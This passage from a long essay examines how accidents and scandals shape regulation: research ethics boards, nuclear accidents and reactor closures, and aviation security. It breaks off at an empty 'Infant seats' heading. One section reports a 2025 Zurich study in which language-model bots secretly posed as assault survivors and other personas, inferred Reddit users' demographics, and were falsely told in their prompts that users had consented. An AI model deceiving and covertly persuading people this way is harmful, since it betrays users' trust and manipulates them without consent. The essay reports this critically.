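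The evidence shows that review takes time and that boards sometimes miss a fatal danger, but it can't show how many dangerous studies researchers redesigned or never proposed because they expected a board to object. That number could be large enough to justify reviewing risky medical experiments. It is much less likely to justify reviewing ordinary interviews and surveys, which rarely hurt anyone.

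### The Reddit experiment

In 2025 a dispute broke out over a kind of study that the people who wrote these rules could not have foreseen. To test whether artificial intelligence could change people's minds, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to post more than a thousand comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They told nobody on the forum until the experiment was over. The bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. For some comments, another model first guessed the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

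In a draft of the results, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, iAfrica reports. The researchers checked each comment for harmful content before posting it. But their instructions to the models falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

A university ethics committee did review the study in advance. It warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. After the forum's moderators complained, the committee formally warned the lead researcher but judged the risks minimal. The researchers decided not to publish. The university promised stricter review, including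 coordination with online communities beforehand, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

The old requirement of consent applied directly to this case. The researchers didn't ask for consent because people who knew they were arguing with a machine might have responded differently. Ethics committees can allow deception in low-risk research, usually on condition that the researchers explain it afterwards. The requirement to weigh risks fit the case less well. Each user may have suffered little, but the forum depends on its members believing that they are talking to other people, and no individual could have consented to the loss of that trust for everyone else.

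Pattullo's 1979 test would have required board review of this study, because it relied on deceit, but not of most of the surveys and interviews that boards now review. Like the present rules, though, the test applied only to research, so a company or political campaign that used the same bots to sell products or win votes would generally not have needed an ethics committee's approval.

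## Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Accidents in 1979, 1986 and 2011 taught the nuclear industry to run its plants more safely, but they also encouraged companies and governments to cancel or close plants. When a reactor closes, other power stations have to replace its electricity, usually by burning coal or gas. Researchers can therefore roughly estimate the harm from closing reactors, which is much easier than estimating the harm from research that was never done. Some economists estimate that the cancellations and closures have killed more people than the accidents did.

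### The accidents and their death tolls

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve on one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel misled the operators into thinking the valve had closed. They believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that people in the area received an average dose of 1.7 millirem, less than they got from natural sources in two days. The highest dose outside the plant was about that of two mammograms. Nobody died, and the presidential commission that investigated expected either no extra cancers or too few to detect.

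Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. Reactor 4 exploded on 26 April 1986 while its operators were running a safety test at low power. In this type of reactor, the RBMK, the nuclear reaction could speed up as the cooling water boiled, and lowering the control rods could briefly raise the power instead of cutting it. The reactor also lacked a full containment building, and it released radioactive material for about nine days. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) reports that the Soviet government told local residents nothing for 36 hours. The explosion and acute radiation sickness killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months. Several thousand people who had drunk contaminated milk as children later developed thyroid cancer, which doctors can usually cure.

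Estimates of the eventual deaths from cancer differ enormously. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies predicted up to 4,000 among the 600,000 people with the highest exposure. A 2006 study led by the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis predicted 16,000 across Europe by 2065, with a plausible range of 6,700 to 38,000, and Greenpeace put the total at about 93,000. Most such estimates rest on one multiplication:

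expected cancer deaths = sum of everyone's doses × risk of death per unit of dose

In 2011 the physicist Lisbeth Gronlund estimated that Chernobyl would cause about 27,000 cancer deaths. She multiplied a total dose of 465,000 person-sieverts (the sievert is a unit of radiation dose) by a risk of 0.057 deaths per person-sievert. This method assumes that risk is proportional to dose, even when the dose is tiny. Nobody can check the estimate by counting, because the predicted deaths are spread among hundreds of millions of Europeans, about a fifth of whom will die of cancer anyway.

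On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people in Japan. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant, the tsunami came over a 5.7-metre sea wall and flooded the backup generators, which were in basements. Without power for cooling, three reactor cores melted. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and was hit by waves of similar height, but it stood on higher ground and shut down safely, and local people took shelter there. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima, a worker who had lung cancer. In 2021 the UN's scientific committee on radiation reported no harm to residents' health that it could attribute to their radiation exposure.

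### What the operators learned

Three Mile Island had a precursor. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power, so the mistake did no serious damage. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote a memo warning that the same thing could do great harm at another plant, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

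The presidential commission concluded that the main problem was how companies trained operators and passed on what they learned, rather than equipment. Within nine months of the accident, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors, many on loan from other power companies, visit each plant about every two years, grade it and report to the company's chief executive. The insurer that the companies jointly own considers the grades when it sets premiums. INPO also circulates reports of near misses and accredits training. Companies began to train operators on full-scale simulators of their own control rooms. They had a strong reason to cooperate, because the public would blame the whole industry for an accident at its worst plant.

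The plants did improve. Poberejsky and Gex report that American reactors produced around 60 percent of their maximum possible output until 1985, and 90 percent by 2000. Events that the federal regulator classed as significant fell from 2.38 per reactor in 1985 to 0.10 in 1997.

INPO wasn't the only reason plants improved. Output rose mostly after 1985, when the regulator was also making changes. In the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners a stronger reason to keep reactors running. Research cited by Makarin and colleagues found that competition made plants more efficient without detectably harming safety. Still, better training dealt directly with what had gone wrong in 1979, and safety and output improved together.

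Engineers also learned from the later accidents. After Chernobyl, they modified the remaining RBMK reactors to shut down faster and behave more stably. The other three reactors at Chernobyl went back into service, and the last ran until 2000. After Fukushima, American plants bought portable pumps and generators that could cool a reactor if a flood disabled its own. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, with an independent one.

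### The American cancellations

Orders for new American reactors had collapsed well before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people treat as the start of the industry's decline. Power companies ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7 percent a year, but growth slowed so sharply after the 1973 oil crisis that companies no longer needed many of the plants they had planned. Construction was also running far over budget. Poberejsky and Gex cite a finding that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations came before the accident.

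Even so, the accident probably led to more cancellations. Companies had cancelled only three reactors under construction before 1979, but 32 between 1980 and 1984. A company loses far more money by abandoning a half-built reactor than by cancelling a planned one, so weak demand explains these cancellations less well than it explains cancelled plans. But very high interest rates in the early 1980s also made delays more expensive, so it is hard to say how many of the 32 cancellations the accident caused.

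Companies that kept building had to follow new rules, which sometimes meant redoing finished work. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared American reactors completed before the accident with those still under construction at the time. The later group took about twice as long to build and cost nearly three times as much, excluding interest. Costs had been rising before 1979 too, so the new rules explain only part of the difference.

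Birkland found that the Three Mile Island accident changed policy little, and Mowl (2005) reports the same in *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting*. That fits Congress but not the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a long list of changes to plants and training. Companies continued to finish reactors after the accident. The commission paused new operating licences for about a year and then resumed issuing them, and the number of working reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to more than 110 in 1990.

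Poberejsky and Gex blame the Three Mile Island accident for about 2.3 million early deaths from air pollution. They compare the United States with a weighted combination of other countries that resembled it before 1979, and conclude that it would have 200 more reactors if the accident hadn't happened. They also assume that continued research would have made reactors about three times as powerful. But the American reactor-building boom had already ended by 1979, while a state-owned company in France was still building quickly. Much of the gap would therefore have opened without the accident.

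### Chernobyl and air pollution

Makarin and colleagues make a similar calculation for Chernobyl. They used data on 34 countries that have had nuclear power, and compared the yearly change in each country's number of working reactors before and after 1986. On average a country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year after the accident. The drop was about 0.7 in democracies and close to zero elsewhere in the simplest version of the comparison. They multiplied the average by the number of countries and by the 38 years since the accident:

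0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389 missing reactors

Next they used satellite measurements of haze from 2001 to 2020 to see how the air in the nearest city changed when a nuclear plant opened. The air became noticeably clearer, and they estimated that this added about 816,000 years of life per plant. Multiplying by 389 plants gives roughly 318 million years of life lost to the slowdown, including 141 million in the United States.

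They warn readers not to take these totals literally, and Chernobyl's effect is difficult to separate from other causes. Every country experienced the accident at the same moment, so the study has no unaffected group for comparison. Oil prices also collapsed in 1986, which made nuclear power less attractive. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* describes the accident as only one of the industry's problems. Economic growth matters too, and *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) cites a study by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann that found that richer countries were significantly more likely to build reactors.

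The timing raises a further doubt, because reactors usually take years to build and most of those that would have opened in 1987 or 1988 were already under construction when Chernobyl exploded. A fall in openings immediately after the accident must largely reflect earlier decisions, such as the American cancellations. GZERO Media (2026) notes that world nuclear capacity also kept growing, though more slowly.

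The multiplication is also flawed because the 389 are reactors, while the figure of 816,000 years is for a whole plant, and many plants have two or more reactors. The American total of 141 million years of life looks too high for another reason. Spread over an 80-year lifetime, it comes to about 1.8 million a year. Common estimates put American deaths from fine-particle pollution at 100,000 to 200,000 a year. If each death shortens a life by about ten years, the annual loss from all sources, including cars and farms, is one to two million years of life. The missing reactors can't plausibly account for nearly all of that.

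The study is more convincing on politics. Donations to American politicians from fossil fuel companies rose by roughly 40 percent relative to those from other companies in the election cycle of the accident, though the estimate is imprecise. After Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often, which had not been true before. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to make many more speeches against nuclear power, but no more about health or clean air. These groups already opposed nuclear power and, like Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, used the disaster to advance their position.

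Makarin and colleagues also point out that building fewer reactors carries a danger, because democracies kept old ones running for longer. They estimate that reactors in democracies became almost four years older on average, relative to those in other countries, than they would otherwise have been. Older reactors have more incidents, and newer designs have much lower estimated risks of core damage. Fear of another Chernobyl may therefore have left some countries with fewer but riskier reactors.

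### Evacuation and cold weather in Japan

The Fukushima evacuation killed many more people than radiation has. Officials in Fukushima Prefecture have certified about 2,300 deaths as indirect results of the disaster, from causes such as exhaustion, interrupted medical care and suicide. Some of these people had lost their homes to the tsunami and would have had to move anyway. But the two neighbouring prefectures, where the tsunami killed about nine times as many people, together certified only about 1,400 such deaths. Most of the difference probably comes from the nuclear evacuation, which displaced some 150,000 people, many for years.

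The Fukushima evacuation harmed frail patients most. In the first days, staff and rescuers took hospital patients and nursing home residents on long bus journeys without proper care, and more than 50 died during or soon after the move. In 2013 the epidemiologist Shuhei Nomura and colleagues found that death rates among evacuees from five nursing homes were about 2.7 times their earlier level. The rate varied greatly with how each home had handled the move, and at one home it did not rise.

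Michio Murakami and colleagues later studied whether the residents of three of these homes and their carers should have stayed. They estimated that the group lost 11,000 days of life in total because of the hurried evacuation. The group would have lost 5,800 days if they had stayed and each received a dose of 100 millisieverts, a large dose for a member of the public. They would have lost 27 days in a careful evacuation, with transport and beds arranged first. For these people the deadly mistake was evacuating in haste, which a rule requiring hospitals to plan evacuations would have addressed better than a ban on reactors.

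By May 2012 Japan had shut down all its nuclear reactors, and apart from two that ran for about a year, none operated again until 2015. Power companies imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions. Prices rose most where companies had relied most on nuclear power. In a 2019 working paper, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used these differences to study electricity use and deaths across 21 large cities. They found that people facing higher prices used less electricity and were more likely to die in very cold weather.

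They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in those cities, which hold 28 percent of Japan's population. If the rest of the country was equally affected, the total would be about 4,500. They concluded that shutting the reactors had killed more people than the accident, to which they attributed 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. The count of evacuation deaths has since nearly doubled, so the conclusion now depends on extending the result from the 21 cities to the whole country.

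That step is reasonable but uncertain, because smaller towns differ in climate and many Japanese homes use kerosene for heating. The government was also urging people to save electricity, most insistently where supplies were short, and the effect of those appeals is hard to separate from that of prices. Panic was also not the only reason for shutting down the reactors. Fukushima had shown that Japanese plants were badly prepared for large tsunamis, and some needed new defences before they could run safely. The study is better evidence against keeping almost every reactor closed for years than against a shorter closure for inspection.

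### Germany's exit

Germany is the clearest case of a country closing reactors that did not face the danger that had caused the accident. It has no tsunamis like Japan's, but days after Fukushima its government took eight of the country's 17 reactors offline, and within three months it had decided to close all 17 by 2022.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2020), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha studied the ten reactor closures from 2011 to 2017. They trained a computer model on hourly data to predict how much electricity each power station would produce, given demand, fuel prices and other conditions. They ran the model once with the reactors that actually stayed open and once as if all 17 had. Nuclear output was on average 53 terawatt-hours a year lower with the closures. Hard coal replaced more than half of the lost output, and imports, gas and lignite, a dirtier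 kind of coal, replaced most of the rest.

By this estimate, air pollution from the extra burning killed more than 1,100 people a year. Valued at $7.9 million each, these deaths account for $8.7 billion of a total cost of about $12 billion a year. A second method, based on pollution monitors near power stations, gave a lower figure for the deaths, $4.3 billion, partly because it counted only people living within 20 kilometres. In the version published in 2022, Jarvis and colleagues put the total at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. emLab's *Out of phase*, a summary by Deschenes, describes data running to 2019.

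One benefit of closing reactors is a lower chance of an accident. Jarvis and colleagues cite estimates that Fukushima will cost $330 billion to $750 billion over forty years, or very roughly €300 billion to €700 billion. At the low end of their range for the cost of the exit and the high end for an accident, closing about ten reactors would pay for itself if they would otherwise have had such an accident about every 230 years, or once in 2,300 reactor-years. The world has had two accidents on that scale in around 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 10,000, the rate assumed in the earlier example of how one accident should change an estimate. So for the closures to pay for themselves, German reactors would have had to be at least four times as dangerous as the world average, or more than 25 times as dangerous at the other end of both ranges.

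A German accident could, however, cost more than Fukushima, because Germany is densely populated and the wind at Fukushima carried most of the fallout out to sea. If it cost four times as much, the exit might just break even under the assumptions most favourable to it. But the average also includes Chernobyl, whose reactor design Germany did not use, so German reactors were probably safer than average. On balance, the exit looks like an overcorrection, at least while Germany was still burning so much coal.

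The harm from Germany's nuclear exit depends heavily on what would have replaced the reactors. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a 2025 preprint, estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tons of carbon dioxide. WePlanet (2026), a group that campaigns for nuclear power, gives 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes by assuming that fossil fuels, nearly all of it coal, replaced almost all the lost output. That is about 1.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each lost megawatt-hour, compared with about 0.7 in the study by Jarvis and colleagues. Germany also raised its renewable energy target after deciding to leave nuclear power. If the exit led people to build wind and solar farms they would not otherwise have built, even the lower estimates overstate the harm.

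Fukushima was only one cause of Germany's nuclear exit. Chernobyl's fallout had reached Germany and strengthened a large anti-nuclear movement. In 2000 a government that included the Green Party agreed with the power companies to close every reactor by about 2022. In 2010, only months before the Fukushima accident, Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives into the 2030s. After the accident, Germany mostly returned to its old plan, though it closed eight reactors at once. Deaths that would have followed under that plan anyway should not be attributed to the accident.

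### The regulatory ratchet

Rules added after an accident tend to stay. Critics of nuclear regulation call this a ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. Each accident reveals a weakness, and regulators add a requirement to address it. Even if later evidence shows that the requirement does little, officials have reason to keep it. The people who would save money from its removal would hardly notice, but the official who removed it could be blamed for the next accident. The same fear of blame gives drug reviewers a reason to delay approvals.

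An invented example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a country has 100 reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident every year. An old rule costs $1 million a year per reactor and lowers that chance by one in a million. Scrapping it would save $1 billion over ten years and add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an accident somewhere in the country. If an accident costs $500 billion, the expected harm from scrapping the rule is $500 million, so scrapping it is worthwhile. But the country already has nearly a 10 percent chance of an accident in those ten years. If one happens, the official who scrapped the rule will have to explain that decision, even though there is only about a 1 percent chance that the rule would have prevented the accident.

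Regulators can also add requirements during construction, as Makarin and colleagues describe, so a company can't know what it has agreed to build. An investor facing that uncertainty may prefer a gas plant, which takes about two years to build, even if the reactor would be cheaper under fixed rules.

Regulators add requirements more often than they remove them, but they have sometimes resisted this tendency. In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened a rule on its own power to place new demands on existing plants. For most such demands, it had to show a substantial gain in safety that was worth the cost. In 2003 it dropped a requirement for certain equipment to remove hydrogen after an accident, because research had found that the equipment did little to reduce the risk.

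Some of the rules that look excessive may be the reason accidents are rare. Reactors achieved their low accident rate under strict regulation. Economists use that rate to argue that closing reactors was a mistake, but it isn't evidence of how safe reactors would be with much less regulation. The most useful evidence would compare each rule's cost with how much it reduces risk, because a total for the whole rulebook combines training that prevented meltdowns with paperwork that didn't prevent any accidents.

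### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Several governments have recently turned back towards nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders intended to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. The orders require the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on licences within 18 months and to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. That year the Japanese government dropped its promise to rely on nuclear power as little as possible, and in January 2026 TEPCO, the company that owns Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident. Belgium's parliament repealed a 2003 law requiring the country's reactors to close.

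On this evidence, the political effect of an accident can last 15 years or more, but it fades, and public opinion can recover too. Gallup found that the share of Americans who favoured nuclear power fell from 62 percent in 2010 to 57 percent in 2012 and 44 percent in 2016, then rose to 61 percent in 2025. Most of the fall came well after Fukushima, when natural gas was cheap, so the accident may not explain much of it. The recovery followed a rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, growing concern about climate change and rising demand for electricity. Few people seem to have changed their minds because they reconsidered the death tolls.

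Distance from an accident does not predict how a country will react. The Kennan Institute observes that countries closer to Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory, and Ukraine itself gets more than half its electricity from nuclear power. Having few other energy sources and a hostile neighbour that sells gas may matter more than having lived through the disaster.

The American reversal could go too far. Jessica Lovering's *When Power Becomes a Liability* describes how Trump fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without cause a few weeks after signing the orders, and an official working on the new rules said the commission would do whatever it was told. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) argues that people came to associate Chernobyl and Fukushima with secrecy, corruption and decisions left in too few hands. Removing rules that cost more than they are worth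 would reverse the ratchet, but weakening the regulator's independence could recreate a condition that helped to cause the Fukushima accident. Another accident could undo the recovery in public support.

Nuclear policy can also change faster than companies can build or restore power stations. No company began building a new American reactor between the late 1970s and 2013, and by then few firms or workers had recent experience. The two reactors begun in Georgia that year cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion and entered service seven years late. In Germany, Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the nuclear exit a strategic mistake in January 2026, but the owners of the closed reactors had already begun dismantling them.

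## Air travel: accident investigation, the September 11 attacks and infant seats

The engineer's warning that might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island never reached the plant. A few years earlier, a warning had similarly failed to pass from one airline to another. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's. Six weeks later, on 1 December, a TWA crew approaching Washington in cloud made the same error and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard.

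### Investigators, near misses and regulators

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting pilots and controllers to report near misses. Many of them distrusted an agency that could fine them or suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the programme. Its staff remove names, look for patterns and send out warnings. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. The reports can reveal a danger before it kills anyone, but they can't show how common a problem is because nobody knows how many people stay silent.

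The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, so it can criticise the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as freely as it criticises an airline. The airline, the manufacturer, the pilots' union and the FAA all supply experts, but the NTSB's own staff write the analysis and its board members vote on the probable cause. The board doesn't decide who is legally liable, and nobody can use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This makes it easier for people to be candid, and for investigators to look beyond the last person who made a mistake and examine the training, equipment and rules that contributed to it.

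The NTSB then makes recommendations, which the FAA must answer within 90 days but need not accept. The FAA also has to consider what a rule would cost and what new dangers it might create. This division of work keeps one terrible crash from turning directly into a rule, and supporters of investigation boards for AI often cite it as a model.

Flying has become far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977, and one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. For American airlines, the FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) gives 25 deaths per 100 million people carried from 1987 to 1994, and 0.3 in the four years to 2011. The second figure looks too low, because a crash near Buffalo in February 2009 killed 49 people aboard, and those deaths alone amount to nearly 2 per 100 million. Even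 at that rate, the risk had fallen by more than 90 percent. In 2024 the airlines' trade association, IATA, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights worldwide. The next year was deadlier, mainly because an Air India jet crashed at Ahmedabad in June, killing 260 people.

Better engines, navigation and simulators explain part of this improvement. The contribution of investigators is clearest for particular causes of accidents, such as windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Windshear contributed to 26 American accidents that killed 620 people between 1964 and 1985. After one of them, at Dallas in 1985, the FAA required airliners to carry windshear warning equipment and installed special radar at airports, and such crashes became very rare.

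Collecting reports of near misses helps only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people in the first major American airline crash in almost 16 years. The NTSB then searched existing records covering little more than three years and found 85 occasions near that airport when a helicopter and an airliner had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had access to these records but had not moved the helicopter route.

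### Road deaths after September 11

The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and made many Americans afraid to fly. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, the psychologist Gigerenzer (2006) examined whether some of them drove instead and died in road accidents. From October to December 2001, Americans flew 12 to 20 percent fewer miles each month than a year earlier. Traffic on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the country's long-distance driving, had been growing by 1 percent a year, but it grew by 5.2 percent in those three months. The extra growth faded and stopped after about a year.

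In each of the 12 months from October 2001, there were more fatal crashes than the average for the same month in 1996 to 2000. After allowing for a slight rise that had begun before the attacks, Gigerenzer counted 1,505 extra crashes, with an average of 1.06 deaths in each:

1,505 × 1.06 ≈ 1,595 extra deaths

That is six times his count of 256 passengers killed on the four hijacked aircraft. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, the economists Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) estimated 327 additional driving deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in all, after accounting for weather, road conditions and existing trends.

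The psychologist Jenny Su and colleagues disputed Gigerenzer's explanation in 2009. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) sets out both sides. Su's team pointed out that American driving had grown by an average of 2.9 percent a year since 1970, so the total growth in late 2001 was normal. They found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, where citations for driving on alcohol or drugs also rose, and they blamed stress. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with figures for each state. Monthly driving per person had risen by 27.2 miles in late 2001, compared with an average of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. Deaths rose most in the states where driving rose most, whether or not they were near New York.

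State totals still can't show that the people who died would otherwise have flown. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a reply to an earlier version of Gigerenzer's argument, raises the question of whether he committed an ecological fallacy by drawing conclusions about individuals from group data.

The fall in flying also looks too small to explain 1,595 deaths. The NTSB's *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004) reports 56.4 million fewer domestic boardings in 2002 than in 2000. American roads then had about 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles. If each lost boarding had put another car on the road for 1,000 miles, about 850 more people would have died. Flying would have grown without the attacks, so the real loss of passengers was larger, but many of them stayed at home, shared a car or drove less far. Switching to cars probably killed hundreds of people, and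 other causes probably account for much of the rest.

People who avoid a form of transport out of fear don't always switch to a more dangerous one. After bombs on Madrid trains killed 191 people in 2004, Spaniards travelled less by train for two months, but road traffic and road deaths both fell. After the London bombings of July 2005, Underground journeys were 7.1 percent below forecast and cycling was 10.6 percent above it. Ayton and colleagues estimate that the increase in cycling led to 214 extra cycling casualties by the end of the year, but they found no rise in car casualties. Few people drive to work in central London, so fewer could switch to a car.

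### The cost of tighter security

Security rules can also push people onto the roads. Before September 2001, American airports screened about 5 percent of checked bags for explosives. Congress then ordered them to screen every bag by the end of 2002. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, compared airports that started early with those that started later. Screening cut the number of passengers starting a journey by about 6 percent. The number changing planes at the same airports, whose bags were not screened again, did not fall, so the inconvenience of screening was probably the cause. On trips under 500 miles, which were the easiest to drive instead, the fall was about 16 percent at the 50 busiest airports.

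They then made a rough estimate of the deaths. In the last quarter of 2002, the fall came to 3.2 million trips, with an average of 2.7 boardings each. Their earlier work suggested 15 extra road deaths for every million lost boardings:

3.2 × 2.7 × 15 ≈ 129 deaths

This estimate is probably too high. The 3.2 million appears to be 6.3 percent of all trips that quarter, although more than 150 airports had not started screening by 19 November. Fifteen deaths per million boardings also implies about 1,000 miles of driving for each boarding. Blalock and colleagues couldn't measure how long the effect lasted, and they expected it to fade as airports installed better equipment. They have good evidence that screening discouraged flying, but much weaker evidence of how many deaths it caused.

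Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, calculate how often terrorists would have to attempt another such attack for a security measure to be worth its cost:

attempts per year = yearly cost / (loss from one successful attack × added share of attempts stopped)

They count only attempts that would succeed without any security, and they put the loss from each successful attack at $50 billion. Air marshals are armed officers who travel on perhaps 5 percent of American flights. Secondary barriers are lightweight gates that block the way to the cockpit while its door is open.

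| Measure | Yearly cost | Added share of attempts stopped | Attempts needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | 2.4 a year |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2% | one in 45 years |
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5% | one in about 200 years |

Stewart and Mueller acknowledge that terrorists can adapt to the security they find, that the measures may not work independently of one another, and that many of the inputs are judgments. The lack of recent hijackings doesn't prove that marshals are unnecessary, because marshals may be deterring them. But marshals fail the test by a wide margin. Even if they stopped twice as many attempts and each attack did $100 billion of damage, they would be worthwhile only if terrorists made more than one attempt every two years.

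### The cockpit door

Strengthened cockpit doors do much better on the same test. The FAA required them by 2003, at a cost of $300 million to $500 million over ten years. Stewart and Mueller assume that a door stops 75 percent of the hijackers who reach it. In their model, this raises the share of attempts that fail from about 73 percent to 93 percent. By the formula above, the doors are worth their cost if there would be at least one attempt every 200 to 330 years.

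A cockpit door designed to stop hijackers can also lock out a pilot. On the Airbus A320, crew outside the cockpit could enter an emergency code that opened the door after a short delay, in case the pilots inside had collapsed. But the designers assumed that the danger would come from the cabin, so they let a pilot inside block the code for five minutes with a switch, in case a hijacker had forced someone to reveal it.

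On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings A320 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people aboard. According to the *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, the captain left the cockpit at 9:30:24, and 29 seconds later the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The buzzer for requesting entry to the cockpit sounded at 9:34:31, and a minute later someone began knocking on the door. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the Alps, killing everyone aboard.

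The Germanwings co-pilot had suffered from severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate would become invalid if the depression returned. The BEA found that he saw several doctors in the months before the crash. Two weeks before it, one of them referred him for psychiatric hospital treatment because of a possible psychosis. Several of his sick notes never reached Germanwings. Pilots could lose their careers if they reported depression, even though they could usually expect protection when they reported an honest mistake.

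Euronews (2016) reports that the investigators wanted less medical secrecy and more help for pilots who feared losing their licences. They did not recommend a new kind of door, because they thought no system could prevent threats from both sides. They considered fingerprint scanners, keys that pilots could carry, and moving the door behind the front toilet. According to FlightGlobal, they concluded that each would weaken security or add cost for little benefit. They also did not recommend a compulsory second person in the cockpit.

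But only three days after the crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times, the Flight Safety Foundation recounts. American airlines already did this. Europe could have acted sooner, because in November 2013 a Mozambican captain had locked out his co-pilot and crashed in Namibia, killing 33 people. EASA later admitted that misuse of the lock from inside "was not fully assessed", FlightGlobal reports.

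EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) describes the agency's online survey on how well the recommendation was working. In July 2016 the agency began letting airlines decide for themselves whether to follow it, after assessing the risks. German airlines dropped the practice in 2017. According to Ynetnews, they said it did not make flying safer and led to "frequent and predictable opening of the cockpit door". A member of the cabin crew had to go in whenever a pilot came out, which gave a hijacker more opportunities.

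In May 2026 EASA reversed its position again. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) restores the two-person recommendation, although an airline can still use another method if it shows that this is equally safe. EASA first adopted the rule in haste after a suicide, but it now has a better reason for it, mainly the risk that a pilot falls ill while alone. In February 2024 a Lufthansa co-pilot lost consciousness with nobody else in the cockpit, and the aircraft flew on autopilot for about ten minutes before the captain got back in. A flight attendant might not be able to stop a pilot who is determined to crash, but can open the door if a pilot collapses. EASA also had evidence from airlines that used the rule, which suggested that its benefits outweighed the added risk.

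The Germanwings crash alone isn't enough to judge whether requiring locked cockpit doors was a bad rule. Locked doors played a part in the Germanwings and Mozambican crashes, which killed 183 people, or about eight for each year since 2003. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 750 people for each hijacked aircraft. At that rate, the doors prevent more deaths than they contribute to if they stop one such hijacking somewhere in the world every 90 years or so. Nobody has established that a locked door also played a part in the loss of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, which vanished in 2014 with 239 people aboard, but if one did, the doors would have to stop one such hijacking every 40 years.

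Passengers are now more likely to fight hijackers, so the cockpit doors may prevent less than they would have in 2001. But getting back into the cockpit doesn't always save the aircraft. In 1999 an EgyptAir captain returned during a dive that the NTSB blamed on his co-pilot, and all 217 people aboard still died. The door requirement was probably a good rule, but regulators should have considered from the start the risk of leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit.

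### Infant seats

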